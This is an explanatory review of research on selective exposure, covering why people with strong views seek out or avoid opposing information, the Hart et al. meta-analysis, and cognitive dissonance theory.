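# Selective exposure: when people with strong views seek out opposing sources and when they avoid them

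## What selective exposure is and what makes a view strong

Selective exposure is any systematic tendency to choose some of the available information over the rest because of what one already thinks. Most of the research concerns a preference for agreement. An agreeing source is one that a reader expects to support what she already believes, prefers or has decided, and an opposing source is one that she expects to challenge it. The technical literature calls these sources congenial and uncongenial. Someone who chooses agreeing sources more often than opposing ones when both are available shows a congeniality bias. The bias is common but has many exceptions, and some of the people who seek out opposing sources hold very strong views.

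Confirmation bias covers the tendencies to search for, interpret and remember evidence in favour of an existing belief, and selective exposure is the search part. But Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) note in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* that some researchers use "confirmation bias" to mean only the choice of agreeing material.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people with such a wish search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion, and use them to build a justification that could persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion only if they find enough support for it. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". Kunda contrasts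 this with reasoning driven by the wish to be right. Research on exposure similarly distinguishes defence motivation, the wish to protect a view one already has, from accuracy motivation, the wish to hold a correct one.

An example from *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) helps to keep the terms apart. A coffee drinker hears that a study has found coffee harmful. If she then sees two headlines, one reassuring and one alarming, and opens the reassuring one, she shows selective exposure. If she also remembers the grandfather who drank six cups a day until he was ninety, forgets the uncle with palpitations, and takes an ambiguous result as good news, she shows confirmation bias in memory and interpretation as well.

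Whether this is motivated reasoning depends on why the coffee drinker does it. She may want to go on enjoying her coffee. Or she may have read twenty reassuring articles over the years, so that her prior (the probability she gives to a claim before seeing new evidence) favours coffee because of what she has read, and a tea drinker who had read the same articles would click on the same headline. The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, because what people want to be true is mostly what they already believe. She might also open the alarming article to find its flaws, and then her choice of an opposing source would be the motivated one. A record of what someone chose to read is therefore not enough to establish their motive. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that turning towards opposing information and turning away from it can both be signs of motivated reasoning.

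### From voters to the laboratory

The modern study of selective exposure began during the 1940 American presidential campaign, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, month after month. They published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. According to Lowery and De Fleur's summary in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), about half of the voters had settled on a candidate by May, and only about eight percent switched sides. As the campaign went on, voters chose material that suited the leanings they already had from their religion, income and place of residence.

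A chapter by Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, reprinted in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960), compares newspapers and radio, the two main media of the day. At each level of education, Republicans read newspapers more than Democrats did, and Democrats listened to the radio more. Each side also thought its own medium was more truthful, though the researchers found this almost only among the better educated. They took the pattern as a sign that people seek out political views like their own.

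This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most American newspapers, including the local one, backed the Republican candidate that year. A Republican who took the paper out of habit got agreeing material without choosing it for its politics. The chapter also reports that voters who had made up their minds read and heard more campaign material than the undecided, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that strong partisans avoid argument. However, the totals don't show how much of that material came from the other side.

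In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people who have committed themselves to a view seek support for it and neglect challenges to escape the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. To test his proposal, researchers needed a setting in which information supporting each side was equally easy to get.

The laboratory design for studying selective exposure has changed little since the early experiments. Participants first take a position. Some report a long-held opinion or a habit such as smoking, while others make a decision on the spot, for instance whether a company should extend a store manager's contract. The experimenter then offers further reading, usually as a list of titles or short abstracts, half supporting the participant's position and half contradicting it. Participants mark what they would like to read, and the experimenter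 counts the marks on each side. In an early version by Adams in 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose between two speeches. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that favoured their own opinion.

Some experimenters count choices, while others collect ratings or reading times. To compare results across experiments, researchers convert them to an effect size d, the difference between agreeing and opposing sources in standard deviation units. The value of d is positive when people prefer agreeing sources and negative when they prefer opposing ones.

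A study of selective exposure has to offer people information from both sides. Hart and colleagues give the example of Richard Nixon's supporters, who paid less attention to anti-Nixon information than other voters did. This difference does not show bias if the supporters also paid less attention to the news in general.

### What the choice task cannot separate

A participant who takes four agreeing articles and one opposing article may be seeking support or avoiding criticism, and the count is the same either way. The difference matters outside the laboratory, where a reader who merely likes support can be happy with a newspaper that prints both sides, but one who dreads challenge will put it down. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online*, criticized earlier work for treating the two tendencies as equivalent, as if people always took one kind of information at the expense of the other.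 Real news stories contain several viewpoints. Among 727 readers of two partisan news sites, Garrett found that expected support attracted people to a story more than expected challenge deterred them.

In a 1986 review, the German psychologist Dieter Frey concluded that avoidance is generally weaker than seeking. But he cautioned that experiments tended to test seeking first, and both kinds of selectivity fade as a session goes on, so avoidance may have looked weak partly because it was tested second. One way to get around this problem is to test whether people will give up money to avoid opposing views. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* (2017) reports an experiment in which most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money so they wouldn't have to hear from the other side. Indifference to opposing material doesn't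 explain those people's choice on that issue.

The selection of articles on offer also affects the results. In *Selective exposure and information quantity*, Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) attributed the conflict between experiments that find a preference for agreement and those that find the reverse to the number of items offered. With ten items, people systematically preferred the agreeing ones. Limiting how many items participants may take seems to strengthen that preference, as Fischer, Jonas and colleagues (2005) reported in *Selective exposure to information*. Experiments also usually offer only one-sided articles, so participants who want both sides in a single article cannot choose one. Brenes Peralta (2017), in *Two sides to every story*, objects that most news outlets still favour balanced reports and that many readers choose them when they can.

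People may also receive mostly agreeing information because their surroundings are full of it, even if they don't prefer it. Researchers call this de facto selective exposure, as with the Republican and his Ohio newspaper. Residential and social segregation may work in the same way. In *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, Repetto (2023) treats segregation as one of the processes that keep people's views consistent, alongside their own selectivity. Web-tracking studies, which record the pages people visit with their consent, provide an exact log instead of relying on faulty memories of what people read, but the log doesn't separate what people preferred from what was readily available.

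The choice task controls for supply by offering equal numbers of articles on each side, but it doesn't control for what participants have encountered before. Greenwald and Sakumura (1967), who studied how people learn agreeing and opposing information, pointed out that people have usually met more of the agreeing kind already. In a choice task, this would make the opposing titles newer to participants. Because people like novelty, a participant may pick an opposing article simply because it is new to her.

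Jonathan Freedman and David Sears relied mainly on the distinction between preference and supply to challenge the whole idea of selective exposure. In 1965 they reviewed fourteen research reports. People in natural settings did receive mostly agreeing information, but experiments that gave people a free choice contradicted the expected preference as often as they supported it. In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) again asked whether people had any psychological tendency to prefer supportive information, or whether their attitudes were merely correlated with the slant of the information that reached them. Many scholars took the answer to be that they had no such tendency, and interest in the subject declined.

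The revival came in the mid-1980s. Cotton reviewed 29 reports in 1985 and Frey reviewed 34 in 1986, and both found considerable support for Festinger. The preference for agreement showed up more under certain conditions, such as when people were highly committed to their view. Preferences for new information and for useful information could hide it unless the experimenter controlled for them. In 2009, a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, which statistically pooled the experiments, confirmed a moderate average preference for agreement.

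### Taking a strong view apart

Commitment, which did much to rescue the theory, is only one of at least five things people mean when they call a view strong. A person can have any one of them without the others.

Extremity is how far a view is from neutral. "Coffee is completely harmless" is more extreme than "coffee is fine for most people". Confidence is how sure a person is that the view is correct. A confident view is not necessarily extreme, because a person can be almost certain of a very moderate claim.

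Commitment is attachment to a view. It grows when people choose a position freely, spend time or effort on it, or explain and defend it to others. A woman who has opened a coffee roastery is more committed to the view that coffee is harmless than an ordinary coffee drinker is, even if they judge the evidence the same way.

Value relevance is how closely an issue touches a person's lasting moral, religious or political values. Abortion and euthanasia are common examples. Coffee has little value relevance for most people but a lot for devout Latter-day Saints, whose church forbids it. Value relevance differs from having a practical stake in an issue, such as a prize for the correct answer. Hart and colleagues expect value relevance to make people defensive, whereas such a prize should make them care more about being right.

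Defensive confidence is the belief that one can successfully defend one's views against attack. It differs from confidence in the view itself. Most people are certain that the earth goes round the sun, but many of them would do badly in a debate with a well-prepared opponent who denied it. Researchers often fail to separate the two. Hart and colleagues count as confidence people's ratings of how sure they are, false feedback about their ability to form accurate opinions, and even chronic anxiety. Yet their reason for expecting confidence to matter is about defensive confidence, since they argue that people who doubt they can refute a challenge will try to avoid one.

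These components should not all affect reading in the same way. Commitment and value relevance make it worse to discover that one is wrong, so they should push people away from opposing sources. Confidence and defensive confidence make that discovery seem unlikely, so people have less to fear from opposing sources and should be more willing to read them. Extremity alone gives no clear prediction, because it describes only where a view lies.

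The components of a strong view tend to occur together. The roaster has argued about coffee for years with customers, relatives and her doctor. Those arguments have tied her livelihood and reputation to her view, so she has more to lose if she is wrong. They have also taught her the studies and the replies to them, so she is better able to defend her view. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, saying that confidence and commitment should have opposite effects but "may, in practice, go hand-in-hand". Their prediction for each assumes that the other stays at a moderate level, which will often not be true of real people with strong views.

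Experimental treatments can be just as ambiguous. Hart and colleagues class participants who expect to justify their view to an audience as highly committed, and therefore more defensive. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify a judgement thought more carefully and showed less bias. Timing probably explains the difference. The participants in the studies Kunda reviews had no preferred conclusion when they learned that they would have to explain themselves, whereas people in exposure experiments have usually taken a side by then.

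A single question about strength can hide the opposing effects of commitment and confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each step up a scale of commitment raises the preference for agreeing articles by 0.3 standard deviations, and each step up a scale of confidence lowers it by the same amount. Among people whose commitment and confidence rise together, a survey that asked only "How strongly do you feel about this?" would show no connection with what they read, even though both affected every person's choices. Someone slightly more committed than confident would lean towards agreeing sources, and someone slightly more confident than committed would lean towards opposing ones, but both could truthfully give the same answer.

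## How much people prefer agreeing sources, and what changes the preference

Reviewers in the 1980s showed that the preference for agreement appears only under some conditions, but they had no figure for its size. To estimate it, Hart and colleagues looked for every study up to February 2008 that had let people choose between agreeing and opposing information, and they asked other researchers for unpublished data. They ended up with 67 reports describing 91 studies. Conditions within one experiment often gave different results, so they treated each condition or subsample as a separate group. For example, the smokers and non-smokers in one experiment count as two groups. In total, there were 300 groups and just under 8,000 people, or about 26 people per group.

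For studies with ratings of the articles, Hart and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the opposing articles from that of the agreeing ones and divided by the standard deviation. For studies with choices, they divided the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing an agreeing article by 1.81, which puts choices on roughly the same scale as ratings. The weighted average over all 300 groups was d = 0.36, which they call a moderate preference for agreement.

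An effect size of 0.36 converts to an odds ratio of exp(1.81 × 0.36) = exp(0.65), or about 1.92. If a participant must choose one of two articles, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that she chooses the agreeing one about 66 percent of the time. The University of Illinois press release *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others* gives the split as 67 percent to 33 percent.

The "two in three" figure holds only for that kind of either-or choice. When participants could mark as many titles as they liked, Hart and colleagues divided the odds of marking an agreeing title by the odds of marking an opposing one. People who mark 58 percent of the agreeing titles and 42 percent of the opposing ones also produce a ratio of about 1.9, even though their selection is fairly mixed.

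The 300 groups also differed much more than chance alone would predict, with a Q (the usual measure of scatter) of 1,355 instead of about 299. Their d values ranged from −1.50 to 3.32, and roughly 80 groups leaned towards opposing sources. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which experiments people happened to run. Studies of business decisions, such as the store manager's contract, averaged 0.20, while studies of politics averaged 0.46 and studies of religion and values 0.48. More studies of topics like abortion and fewer of business decisions would have raised the overall average, even with the same people.

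### The conditions

Hart and colleagues therefore sorted the groups by features of the people, the issue and the information. The table gives the average d for the main conditions, with the number of groups in parentheses. The figure for low commitment comes only from studies that compared levels of commitment.

| Condition | Stronger preference for agreement | Weaker or reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
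| Commitment to the view | High: 0.42 (117) | Low: 0.15 (9) |
| Value relevance of the issue | High: 0.51 (120) | Low: 0.24 (180) |
| Confidence in the view | Low: 0.45 (40) | High: 0.23 (36) |
| Quality of the opposing information | High: 0.40 (173) | Low: 0.01 (23) |
| Closed-mindedness | High: 0.69 (6) | Low: 0.11 (6) |
| More useful side for the task | Agreeing: 0.54 (17) | Opposing: −0.39 (11) |

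Committed people were more selective. Smokers count as committed here because they have freely spent so much time smoking, and they supply some of the clearest contrasts. In four experiments that Brock and Balloun published in 1967, the smokers' preference for agreeing messages ran from 0.74 to 1.21, while the non-smokers' ran from −0.06 to 0.42. (Smokers also have their health at stake, so commitment may not be the whole explanation.)

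Hart and colleagues judged value relevance themselves. They classed abortion, euthanasia and the raising of children as issues that touch people's lasting values, and hiring decisions and choices between gifts as issues that don't. In either-or choices, people pick about 72 agreeing articles in 100 on the first group of issues and about 61 on the second.

Usefulness made the largest difference and was the only condition in the table that reversed the preference. When the opposing side was more useful, for instance because participants expected a debate or had to write an essay against their own view, they chose the agreeing article only about a third of the time. In the University of Illinois release, Dolores Albarracín, one of the leaders of the study, compared this to a buyer who loves a house but still pays an inspector to look for faults.

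In the row on quality, "quality" means the source's expertise. For a financial decision, an economics professor counts as high quality and a fifteen-year-old student as low. Hart and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of defensiveness, since strong opposing information threatens people and weak opposing information doesn't. But in nearly all the studies, the two sides matched in quality (the correlation is 0.96). Low-quality opposing articles almost always came with low-quality agreeing ones, so people may not have much wanted to read either.

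In 1981, Dieter Frey varied the expertise of agreeing and opposing sources separately. In one experiment, participants preferred the agreeing source when it was an expert, whether the opposing source was an expert (0.58) or not (0.69). When only the opposing source was an expert, the preference disappeared (−0.01). This suggests that an agreeing source's expertise attracts people more than an opposing source's expertise deters them. Across all the studies that varied quality, the effect of the agreeing source's quality was also more robust than the effect of the opposing source's.

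Hart and colleagues grouped the conditions by motive. Those they linked to defence motivation, such as commitment, value relevance and confidence, accounted for 13 percent of the variation between groups, and those they linked to accuracy motivation added 7 percent. About 80 percent remains unexplained. Almost all the evidence for accuracy motivation comes from the effect of how useful the information was. People with something to gain from a correct answer, such as a prize, were no less selective than others.

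The review chapter *Selective Exposure and Attention* (Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick, 2022) describes a later experiment with a similar result. Winter and colleagues promised participants a $50 gift card for the most accurate arguments about the American government's surveillance programmes. Participants still preferred agreeing articles, particularly if they already held strong attitudes. They may have thought those articles were the accurate ones. Usefulness is also an odd measure of the wish to be right, because someone may study the other side to win a debate without wanting to find out whether she is wrong.

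### Commitment and confidence pull in opposite directions

In the table, commitment raises the preference for agreement and confidence lowers it, but Hart and colleagues warn that the two often occur together. In the studies that compared levels of commitment, the preference was 0.15 at low commitment and 0.43 at high, an increase of 0.28. In the studies that compared levels of confidence, it was 0.53 at low confidence and 0.19 at high, a decrease of 0.34. If the two effects simply add up, the preference would fall by only 0.06 in a person who goes from low to high on both.

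That sum is right only if commitment affects confident and unsure people in the same way, and it may not. Committed people might enjoy opposing sources if they expect to win every argument, but dread them more than anyone if they expect to lose. Hart and colleagues entered all the conditions into one regression, which adjusts each for the others, but they report no test of whether the effect of commitment depends on confidence.

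The data could hardly separate the effects of commitment and confidence. Most experimenters had neither measured nor manipulated confidence, and Hart and colleagues gave such groups the middle score, so 224 of the 300 groups counted as moderately confident. For some of the remaining groups, they based both scores on the same fact, so those groups can't help to separate the two. For example, Hart and colleagues scored the participants with strong attitudes in Hillis and Crano's 1973 study of attitudes to abortion as high in both commitment and confidence.

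### How firm the figures are

The average is a fairly reliable summary of the experiments it includes. It changes only slightly, to 0.38, under a stricter method that lets the true preference vary from one setting to another. Hart and colleagues also repeated their analysis of which conditions change the preference after merging related groups, which reduced the number of groups from 300 to 211, and the pattern stayed the same. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

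Those experiments may not represent people in general. The median study dates from 1981, before anyone read news online. University students made up 84 percent of the samples, and 86 percent of the groups took part in a laboratory. Students may well be poor subjects for this question, because many of them have not yet had time to form settled views. The 13 groups that were not made up purely of university or high school students averaged 0.66, compared with 0.35 for the students. Frey wrote or co-wrote the papers behind more than 120 of the 300 groups, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of German researchers who favoured a few designs.

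The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. Under the stricter method, value relevance, usefulness, commitment and quality all still make a statistically significant difference. The effect of confidence just misses the usual threshold for significance, and it remains nonsignificant after adjusting for the other conditions. Closed-mindedness makes a significant difference only when the analysis is limited to the three studies that compared closed-minded with open-minded people. The figure of −0.39 for useful opposing information comes from only 11 groups, but the effect is large enough to hold up in every test Hart and colleagues applied.

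Of the two kinds of strength, commitment has much better evidence than confidence, so it is a little unfortunate that the University of Illinois put the confidence result in the headline of its press release.

Individual studies disagree about the effect of confidence. Inge Brechan's unpublished 2002 master's thesis found that confident people preferred agreeing sources more strongly than unsure people did, by 1.72 to 1.07 in one study and 1.79 to 0.99 in another. Thayer found a small difference in the opposite direction in 1969, with 0.07 for confident people and 0.36 for unsure people. Canon found that confidence reduced the preference for agreement, but when Freedman partly repeated the experiment, confident and unsure participants made virtually the same choices.

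Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Brechan asked people how confident they were in their attitudes, whereas Thayer gave participants false feedback about their ability to form accurate ones. People who say they are confident have often held a view for years and grown attached to it. An experimenter's feedback can make people feel surer of a view without making them more attached to it.

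The other studies fit this pattern less neatly. In a 1965 study, Berkowitz also measured confidence, and his confident participants strongly preferred opposing sources. In a 1982 experiment by Frey, participants who had just learned that their decision had turned out very badly preferred criticism of it (−0.72), while those told it had turned out very well preferred support (0.74). Hart and colleagues scored the first group as unsure and the second as confident. But people who have just made a bad decision may want to know what went wrong, which is different from doubting an opinion about abortion.

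### Other meta-analyses and newer studies

A smaller meta-analysis had appeared seven years before the one by Hart and colleagues, who believed that all earlier reviews had been qualitative. *Selective Exposure and Dissonance after Decisions* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2002) combined 16 studies from 1956 to 1996, with 1,922 participants, and found a correlation of 0.22 between dissonance and selective exposure, or a d of about 0.45 by the standard formula. This is only loosely comparable with Hart and colleagues' average of 0.36, because D'Alessio and Allen were testing Festinger's explanation, not measuring how much people prefer agreement overall. Still, their result gives no reason to think that 0.36 is badly wrong for experiments of that period.

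Later meta-analyses have mostly been about other questions. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge political information rather than which information they choose. They found an average correlation of 0.245 for partisan bias, almost the same among liberals (0.235) as among conservatives (0.255).

In *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, Buder and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 320 German students and pooled the results. Participants read comments in a discussion forum and could reply to them. The more a comment clashed with a participant's attitude, the more likely they were to reply, especially if the forum favored their side. Replying differs from choosing what to read, but people do both on a forum, and few of the older experiments let participants reply.

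Researchers still rely on a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues for the average preference for agreeing sources. Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick take their figures for defence and accuracy motives from it, and an article by Appel and colleagues, accepted in October 2025, cites it for the preference.

Results from newer single studies vary about as widely as those from the old ones. An online experiment by Klebba and Winter (2024) is at the low end. It gave 1,118 German internet users four minutes to browse a mock news site with articles for and against COVID-19 vaccination, some of them genuine news and others disinformation. Participants opened an average of 0.64 agreeing and 0.58 opposing genuine articles, and 0.67 agreeing and 0.56 opposing false ones. Dividing the differences by their standard deviations gives a d of roughly 0.08 for genuine articles and 0.15 for false ones, both well below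 0.36.

An Austrian experiment during the pandemic produced a far stronger result. In *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement* (2022), 391 people chose between two real news items, an alarming one from the broadcaster ORF and one from its competitor Servus TV. Their choice correlated at about 0.5 with how dangerous they thought the virus was and what they thought of the government's response. A reviewer of the study pointed out that the researchers hadn't measured what news participants had seen before, which may have inflated the estimate. Regular ORF viewers would tend to choose the ORF item and would also have got some of their opinions from ORF.

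The preference for agreeing sources can differ between the two sides of one issue, even within the same study. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* (2022) reports on Spaniards who could read arguments for or against more support for refugees, with a larger prize for reading the opposing ones. Even so, 67.7 percent of those in favour of more support chose the agreeing arguments, compared with 48 percent of those against it. The overall figure of 58.6 percent describes neither side well, and a different issue might have reversed the gap.

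Laboratory averages may also overstate the preference in everyday life. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (2026) points out that participants who can choose only between material for and against a position may look more selective than they would if they could read about an unrelated topic. Outside the laboratory, many people offered two articles on migration would read about something else, such as football.

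Attempts to repeat individual experiments have cast more doubt on the conditions said to change the preference than on the average preference. One of the three studies behind the closed-mindedness figures, by Lavine, Lodge and Freitas (2005), had only 92 participants. After thinking about their own death, those who scored high on authoritarianism, a taste for obedience and convention, strongly preferred agreeing articles on capital punishment (0.74), while those who scored low had no preference (0.00). Without the reminder of death, the two groups hardly differed. Klebba and Winter designed their much larger experiment to test this combination of threat and authoritarianism. They used news articles about cancer and refugees as the threats, and neither made authoritarians more selective. FORRT's replication database entry *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information* lists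 the attempt as a failure. The change of topic and the milder threats may have contributed, but the original study was also too small to give a reliable result.

Fischer and colleagues found that the preference for agreeing articles depends on how many articles are on offer. In the first of their 2008 experiments, people preferred agreeing articles when offered ten (d = 0.46) and opposing articles when offered two (d = −0.39). A replication published in 2015 succeeded, but another published in 2023 failed. The number of articles could affect the average preference in the meta-analysis, because its experiments most often offered two items on each side, far fewer than any search engine or news site does.

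Newer evidence complicates the finding on confidence. Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick describe a 2014 study by Jang of what a national sample of Americans read about controversial scientific topics. People who felt they didn't know enough read material that challenged their beliefs. Only those who were fully confident in their attitudes, or who based their judgement on their religious identity, preferred material that agreed with them. The result for religious identity fits the finding on value relevance, but the result for confidence is opposite to Hart and colleagues' average result, perhaps because the confident readers were also committed to their views.

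## Discomfort, commitment and values: why strong views lead to avoidance

On average, people are more selective when they are committed to a view or when it touches their values, but the averages don't show why. The usual explanation is still Festinger's, that opposing information makes these people uncomfortable, so they avoid it. Some steps in his account have much better evidence than others.

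### From commitment to discomfort

Festinger begins with what a person knows or believes about herself and the world. Two of these beliefs are dissonant if, considered apart from the rest, one implies the opposite of the other. For example, "I drink six cups of coffee a day" is dissonant with "coffee damages the heart", because the second is a reason not to do the first.

The discomfort that leads to avoidance starts with commitment. Someone who hasn't decided has no decision to defend, and Festinger expects her to read about all the options fairly evenly. Once she decides, every drawback of the option she chose and every attraction of the one she turned down is dissonant with what she has done. For example, a woman who is thinking of opening a coffee roastery can read an alarming study with an open mind before she signs the lease, but after she signs, the same study is a reason to think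 she has made an expensive mistake.

The amount of dissonance depends on how many beliefs conflict and how important they are. Festinger describes it as a function of a weighted proportion, and the simplest version is

$$D = \frac{C}{C + S}$$

where C is the total importance of the beliefs that conflict with the decision and S is the total importance of those that support it. Suppose the roaster's reasons to be happy with her business have a total importance of 9, and her worries about coffee and health have a total of 3. Her dissonance is 3/12, or 0.25. A reassuring article of importance 3 would lower it to 3/15, or 0.20, and an alarming article of the same importance would raise it to 6/15, or 0.40. She has a reason to read the first and a reason to avoid the second.

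In this version, her reason to avoid is stronger than her reason to seek, because the alarming article adds 0.15 and the reassuring one removes only 0.05. The ratio between the two changes is always S/C, here 9 to 3, so avoidance should be the stronger motive for anyone with more reasons for her decision than against it. But Frey's 1986 review and Garrett's study of partisan news readers both suggest the opposite. Festinger didn't commit to this exact formula, and a reader who expects to find flaws in the alarming article would give it less weight. Still, the mismatch suggests that discomfort doesn't fully explain selective exposure.

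Festinger also tied avoidance to the discomfort of dissonance that a person already feels. Someone who feels little or none has no such reason to seek agreement or avoid challenge. Festinger allowed that people might fear dissonance in advance, but he thought a strong fear was probably rare. His theory predicts avoidance when people have committed themselves but have doubts, so a strong view alone is not enough. This fits the meta-analytic finding that commitment raises the preference for agreement and confidence lowers it.

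Values contribute to avoidance through what Festinger calls resistance to change. A belief resists change if giving it up would be painful or mean losing something, or if it fits with many other beliefs that would conflict with the new one. An ordinary coffee drinker can change her mind about coffee without revising her other beliefs, but a devout Latter-day Saint who decided that coffee was fine would also have to reconsider the authority of her church. She would find it much easier to avoid an article defending coffee than to be persuaded by it.

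### When avoidance should reverse

Resistance to change also limits how much dissonance a person can feel. If the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs becomes greater than the resistance of the weaker one, the person changes that belief and the discomfort goes away. Festinger therefore predicted that someone close to this limit may deliberately look for information that increases her discomfort, because a little more will make her change her mind.

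The preference for agreeing sources should therefore be absent when there is no dissonance, grow to a maximum at some moderate level, then shrink and finally turn into a preference for opposing sources. If the roaster has palpitations, falling sales and a doctor who keeps mentioning caffeine, she may read the studies most critical of coffee until she can bring herself to sell the business.

The curve also helps explain why committed people avoid opposing sources. Commitment raises resistance and therefore the ceiling, so a committed person needs more doubt before she turns to the other side. At the same level of dissonance, a half-hearted owner might already be reading about how to sell a roastery while a devoted one still reads only good news. The theory also implies that some people who read opposing sources have almost no doubts, while others have so many that they are about to give in.

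The evidence for the curve is old and rather thin. Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2008) report in *The Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* that Rhine found such a curve in 1967, with people's efforts to reduce dissonance rising to a peak and then falling as they prepared to change their position.

In Frey's 1982 experiment, participants preferred criticism after a very bad outcome, which fits the far end of the curve. Those who had a very good outcome should have had hardly any dissonance, and so hardly any preference for support, but they preferred support about as strongly as the other group preferred criticism. The two groups look more like points on a downward slope than the two ends of a hump.

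The curve also makes the theory harder to refute. It allows people to prefer agreeing sources, opposing sources, or neither, depending on how much dissonance they have. Unless experimenters measure dissonance separately, they can fit almost any result to some part of the curve afterwards.

### What people give up to avoid the other side

Brannon, Tagler and Eagly reported in 2007 that people with stronger attitudes made more selective choices. They measured attitude strength, which is broader than commitment in Festinger's sense, so their result supports his account only indirectly.

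Metzger and colleagues cite this paper as one of several that use dissonance to explain why people choose like-minded news. They object that no study had measured whether readers feel dissonance when news challenges their views. Readers might instead choose like-minded sources because they find them more credible. Festinger himself conceded that most of the data on what people read and listen to could have other causal explanations.

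Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, tested whether people would give up possible winnings to avoid opposing views, and asked them for their reasons. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage, they recruited 202 Americans online and asked which side they were on. By default, participants would read eight statements from the other side and enter a draw for $10. They could read eight statements from their own side instead, but the prize would then be $7. Of the 202 participants, 127 (63 percent) chose their own side and the smaller prize, as did 62 percent of the 245 new participants when the researchers repeated the experiment.

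The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Participants didn't know their odds of winning, and if there was one prize for all 202 of them, the $3 difference was worth about a cent and a half to each. The study also offered no neutral option, such as eight statements about gardening, so some participants may have given up the money because they liked reading statements they agreed with, even if they didn't much mind the opposing ones.

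A Canadian study in the same paper better separates the two motives. Before the 2015 federal election, Frimer and colleagues asked people how interested they were in hearing why others planned to vote for the Conservative leader or for the leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, using 47 undecided voters as a baseline. Supporters of both parties were more interested than the undecided voters in hearing from their own side, but only the New Democrats were clearly less interested in hearing from the other side (d = −0.65). The Conservatives' difference was small enough to be chance (d = −0.22), though there were only 28 of them. So among the Conservatives, most of what looked like avoidance could have been attraction to their own side.

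Another study covered seven American controversies. Donald Trump's supporters had the largest preference for their own side of any group, measured in standard deviations. Yet on a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested), they rated their interest in hearing from his opponents at 20 and from fellow supporters at 65. Trump's opponents rated their interest in hearing from his supporters at −29, which looks much more like avoidance.

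Across all the studies, liberals and conservatives were about equally selective (d = 0.63 and 0.58, respectively). Some individual studies found a difference between the two sides, but not consistently in one direction. Familiarity with the opposing arguments did not explain the avoidance, because participants knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies'. In the same-sex marriage experiment, the more extreme participants were no more likely than the moderates to give up the larger prize. However, Frimer and colleagues measured how extreme people were on social issues in general, not on same-sex marriage in particular.

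To find out why people avoid the other side, Frimer and colleagues asked another 236 Americans about hearing someone explain a view on same-sex marriage. Participants asked to imagine someone who disagreed with them expected the conversation to be less pleasant, take more effort, and be more likely to cause a fight or harm the relationship. These expectations helped explain why they were less interested in hearing the person's view. Expected unpleasantness played a role on both sides, but worry about the relationship did so only among opponents of same-sex marriage.

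These answers may be partly justifications, since participants gave them just after saying how interested they were. The statistical analysis also didn't cleanly separate the questions about unpleasantness from those about the relationship. It is hard to see how values or commitment could explain why people preferred to hear from their own side even on whether Coke is better than Pepsi or an aisle seat is better than a window seat. Values may strengthen the preference, as the meta-analysis suggests, but people can show it when no values are at stake.

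### Expected and actual discomfort

Frimer and colleagues asked people how they expected to feel, and people can be wrong about that. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) compares such forecasts with what people actually felt, in five studies with 2,455 participants. Hillary Clinton's voters felt less bad than they had expected when they watched Trump's inaugural address and when they read statements by his voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the opposing party. They erred mainly because they underestimated how much they would agree with what they heard.

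When Dorison and colleagues corrected participants' forecasts of how they would feel, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34 percent. This is stronger evidence that expected discomfort causes avoidance than a correlation would be, because changing what people expected to feel also changed what they chose. But most of the selectivity remained. Some participants may not have believed the correction, and expected discomfort is probably only one of several causes.

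The mistake can also persist because avoiding opposing views prevents people from correcting it. Someone who switches off whenever the other side's senator appears will never find out that she would have agreed with a third of the speech.

It is less clear that the discomfort people expect is dissonance. Minson and Dorison review three explanations for why opposing views are unpleasant. The first is Festinger's, that a challenge to a person's views threatens her sense of herself. The second is naïve realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. A person with this illusion thinks that people who disagree with her must be ignorant or biased, so she finds listening to them exasperating. The third is that opposing arguments take effort to process. Minson and Dorison find the strongest evidence for naïve realism, but think the question needs more systematic research.

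The three explanations are easy to confuse. Frimer and colleagues counted expected anger and effort as signs of dissonance, but naïve realism would also predict the anger, and the third explanation is about effort. Researchers could tell them apart by varying the quality of the opposing argument. A strong argument should bother people most if they avoid challenges because they fear being wrong, while a weak one should be at least as annoying if they avoid them because their opponents seem foolish.

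### Unpleasant articles that agree

*Miserable But Validated* (Hillman, 2024), a doctoral thesis, suggests that people don't choose news simply to feel good. In its first study, participants chose between pairs of articles, one negative in tone that agreed with their beliefs and one positive that disagreed. They tended to choose the negative article, even though they expected it to lower their mood, and this tendency was stronger among people with more extreme beliefs. A second study, which varied agreement and tone separately, gave similar results.

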